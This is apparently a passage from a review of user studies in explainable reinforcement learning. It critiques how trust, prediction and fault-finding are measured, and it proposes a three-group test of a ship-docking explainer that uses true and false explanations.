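Researchers can also test whether people trust the agent to the right degree. Suppose a policy docks safely in 95 per cent of slow approaches and 60 per cent of fast ones. A seafarer who expects it to succeed in 90 per cent of both is about right on the slow approaches but far too trusting on the fast ones. An explanation that raised both expectations to 95 per cent would be harmful overall, because it would make the seafarer even more overconfident about fast approaches.

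### What ratings leave out

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent. Their answers can show that a display is confusing, but not whether an explanation is true, because the raters don't know what the policy's action depended on. A person can also be satisfied with an explanation and then take over from the agent at the wrong moment.

Higher trust is not always an improvement. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 of 70 people received explanations. The trial tested whether participants could identify the causes of an agent's failures, which is a useful measure. The researchers also predicted that the explanations would increase trust, but someone who has just learned why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less.

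A pilot in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates that preferences have the same limits as ratings. The explainer answers questions such as "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right and then up?" It temporarily raises the value of the actions the user asked about, which produces an alternative policy that gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. It then simulates both policies in a model of the environment and lists the consequences that differ, such as ending up next to a monster. This method runs the policy itself instead of an imitation, but a poor model of the environment would still predict false consequences.

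Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said what had influenced their choices. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, and explanations with plenty of information to those with little. The researchers caution that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple task, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

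The result suggests that a crew might rather read about the coming manoeuvre than about a single thruster command, which is all that a linear model tree explains. However, the pilot shows only what people like to read, because participants did not have to predict anything or make a decision.

### Predicting what the agent will do

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) gave participants a prediction test. Their explainer starts with a hand-drawn graph of causes and effects. For the strategy game StarCraft II, the graph connects the number of supply depots to the number of enemy units and buildings destroyed. While the agent trains, the software fits equations for how each action changes these quantities.

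Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The software compares the current number of depots (1) with the best number according to its equations (3). It answers that the agent is adding depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them equally into four groups. One group saw only clips of the game. Another also read which quantities each action was likely to increase. The third group received simple causal explanations, and the fourth received more detailed ones. After five clips, everyone predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

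| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Simpler causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Quantities each action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little that helped them predict. People given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those in the two non-causal conditions, but people given the detailed ones did not. When "I don't know" earned no points, the best group averaged 10.90 and the worst 8.47. This is a modest gain, from about 4.2 correct predictions out of eight to about 5.5.

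Participants who received the simpler causal explanations made better predictions than the group without explanations, but they did not rate their understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher. The ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

Better predictions don't prove that the explanations gave the agent's reasons. The equations describe how actions change the game, not how the policy chooses between them. To predict an action from the equations, the software assumes that the agent is trying to follow the best policy and picks the action that would correct the largest shortfall. The best version predicted the StarCraft agent's action 94.7 per cent of the time, but no version exceeded 57 per cent for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well. If an agent did something sensible for an odd reason, this explainer would still give the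 sensible reason, and people might predict the next move correctly anyway.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by showing people part of the agent's own calculation. They built a simple strategy game and an agent with six networks, each estimating one kind of future reward, such as the reward for destroying an enemy fort. The agent adds up the six estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The two kinds of explanation were bars that show the separate estimates and saliency maps that highlight the parts of the game state that affect those estimates most.

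The 124 participants had no background in computer science or AI. Each saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 points in the game, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but they were not consistently better at predicting its actions. Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the situation and did not improve over the session. When the agent made an unexpected choice, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, most people in every group failed to predict it.

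At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some complained that they couldn't tell which information mattered. Van der Waa's participants had preferred explanations with ample information, but these results suggest that more information can make a quick decision harder. This supports giving seafarers a simpler docking display than developers get.

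In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), separate models estimate the influence of each kind of reward while the policy trains, without affecting what it does. This makes them closer to the docking tree than to Anderson's bars. The influence of reward source c on action a in state s is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × the highest U_c(s′, a′) over all next actions a′

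where r_c is the reward received from that source, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future rewards. The absolute value makes a danger count as an influence in the same way as a goal.

Suppose falling down some stairs loses the agent 10 points and ends the episode, the stairs are two steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping towards them has an influence of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping away leaves the agent three steps from them, so the influence is 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. This difference can be used to explain that the agent turned away because of the stairs.

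But the formula assumes that every later action heads for the stairs, which the policy may never do. So the numbers measure how close an action brings the agent to a source of reward, not how much that source affected the policy's choice. If the agent turned away for another reason, the formula would still credit the stairs. A prediction test for this explainer should include such cases.

In the prediction test in *CausalXRL* (2026), the control group could look back at earlier game states. The other group received a causal model of the current situation but could not look back. The test therefore compares having explanations to having a record of the past. A live explainer would normally be added to the information a crew already has, so both groups in a docking test should be able to look back at earlier states.

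### Finding faults

Anderson's agent had a fault that its behaviour did not reveal. During training, it sometimes acted at random and attacked its friends, so it learned to expect penalties for attacking them. After training, it no longer acted at random, but its estimates still included those penalties, even for many attacks on enemies. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Roughly half of the participants saw the bars, which made the fault visible, but only about one in eight of them noticed it.

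Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tested fault-finding more directly. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on "hint pixels", a set of green dots on the screen. Because the researchers knew about this fault, they could tell whether the students had found it. Without saliency maps, 67.7 per cent thought this agent was mainly watching the ball. With the maps, 67.7 per cent identified the hint pixels. The same students watched the same videos twice, so the second viewing might have helped a little even without the maps.

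Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, planted a different kind of fault. They changed ten of an agent's decisions in a driving simulator and asked seven developers to find anything abnormal. Their system, LangXRL, works out what influenced a decision by checking how it changes when the agent does not observe a particular object, then writes a sentence about the strongest influence. The developers found 87.1 per cent of the changes with LangXRL and 66.2 per cent with an older system that had learned from explanations written by people.

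All 14 participants, half of them end users, also drove a car themselves among cars controlled by the agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3 per cent of attempts after using LangXRL and 68.4 per cent after using the older system. The abstract gives the improvement as 25.1 per cent, which matches neither the difference of 21.9 percentage points nor the relative increase of 32 per cent. Wu and colleagues don't describe varying the order in which people used the two systems, so practice may explain some of the gain. The study also had no group without explanations.

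The planted faults may have been easier to find than real ones. One developer noticed them in a StarCraft task when the explanation highlighted a unit's poor health but the unit attacked instead of hiding. The explanation and the action disagreed because the researchers had changed the action. If the network itself had learned to attack at the wrong time, the two might have matched. Training an agent with a known flaw, like the one that relied on the hint pixels, is a better way to test whether explanations help developers find flaws in a policy.

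### Reading a tree of unnamed features

In their 2026 ReShap study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a surrogate decision tree for MsPacman and asked which action it would choose in each of four game states. They recorded the answers, the time taken and how much participants trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

The first question gives feature 2 as 6909.615, feature 4 as 2007.798 and feature 12 as 15111.683. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features, which come from a neural network that compresses the game's images, have no clear meaning. To answer, a participant compares each number with a threshold, follows the branches and reads the action at the end. Someone who had never heard of Pac-Man could get all four questions right, because the answers don't depend on what the numbers represent.

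Success therefore shows that people can follow the tree's steps, but not that they understand why Ms. Pac-Man turned left or that they could recognise a bad move. Testing this is still useful, because a tree that people can't follow is unlikely to help them.

The correct answer was also the tree's action rather than the policy's. If a tree matches its policy in 80 per cent of states, a person who reads the tree perfectly will predict the policy correctly in only 80 per cent. The published tree is cut to three levels for readability, but the fidelity and return figures come from the full tree, so a person who reads the short version correctly may not even predict the full tree's action.

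The questions don't fit the published tree either. Its worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. A participant who knew only features 2, 4 and 12 could not get past the first test. Qian and colleagues write that they based the questions on this tree, so it is unclear what the participants saw.

The trust ratings are just as hard to interpret. One part of the paper describes people comparing clips of the policy and the surrogate, but another describes only a single rating of the tree after the four questions. The study also had no control group. The conclusion that the surrogates preserve "human comprehensibility and trust" goes well beyond this evidence.

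The same paper's lunar lander trees are a better candidate for a user study. They use named features, and one path leads to firing the main engine when the craft is falling and is not rotating beyond a set rate. Researchers could let people study that tree, take it away, and ask what the policy will do in new situations, so that participants have to use what they learned about the lander.

### A test with true and false explanations

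A test of the docking explainer needs three groups of people, all watching the same simulated dockings. The first group sees the ship, its state and the network's commands. The second also sees the tree's explanations, and the third sees plausible but false explanations in the same format instead. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether people benefited from the content of the explanations or just paid more attention because there was something to read.

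Researchers could make a false explanation by swapping the credit given to two features, so that the display attributes braking to an obstacle when the network was responding to speed. The network's commands would stay the same. Researchers could confirm which explanations are true by running a copy of the network with each feature changed. A separate group of people could then rate how plausible each explanation is, and the researchers would keep only pairs of true and false explanations that seem equally plausible.

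*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) is a partial precedent. Participants watched clips of Pacman and judged whether saliency maps matched the clips. In half of the 20 test trials, the maps came from a different clip. Participants could link the maps to the right game situations, but they knew to look for mismatches. A crew would not be looking for mismatches, so the docking test should not ask people to judge the explanations until the end.

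Each docking would pause at a moment when the participant has a few seconds to leave the policy in control or take over. The researchers would run the simulator forward from that moment, once with the policy and once with an experienced person steering. Taking over is correct if the policy crashes and the person does not. Situations in which both crash should be left out. A set of 40 dockings could look like this:

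| | Tree's explanation is right | Tree's explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy docks safely | 12 | 8 |
| Policy crashes | 12 | 8 |

In the 16 dockings where the tree is wrong, the second group would see its actual mistakes without any warning. The researchers would analyse these separately, because they show what happens when people rely on a faulty explainer. The main comparison would use the other 24. Here are three possible results, with invented percentages of correct decisions:

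| Behaviour alone | True explanations | False explanations | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 75 | 65 | True reasons help, and people largely ignore false ones |
| 65 | 75 | 75 | The display helps, but the truth of its reasons makes no difference |
| 65 | 75 | 50 | People rely on the reasons, so false ones mislead them |

A satisfaction survey could give the same result in all three cases. The report should also separate missed crashes from needless takeovers, since an explanation might reduce one while increasing the other.

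If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study would need about 36 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Allowing for all three comparisons raises this to about 48 per group, or 144 people in total. That many seafarers would be hard to recruit, but a study the size of Wu's could easily miss a difference of that size. Each person should see only one kind of explanation, because someone who discovers a false one may stop believing the true ones.

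Half of the dockings in this test end in a crash if nobody intervenes, so participants will soon expect crashes. A longer session with only one or two crashes would be closer to real supervision, where people get used to the policy succeeding and may stop checking.

The results would also show how accurate the explainer has to be. Suppose correct explanations raise the share of correct decisions by 10 points and wrong ones lower it by 20. If a fraction e of the explanations are wrong, the average gain is 10(1 − e) − 20e, which falls to zero when a third are wrong. An explainer that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would help on average, but it could still do harm in situations where its errors are concentrated. The docking tree differed most from the network when the network crashed, which is when correct decisions matter most. If half of its explanations were wrong in those episodes, the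 crew's share of correct decisions would be 5 points lower with the display than without it.
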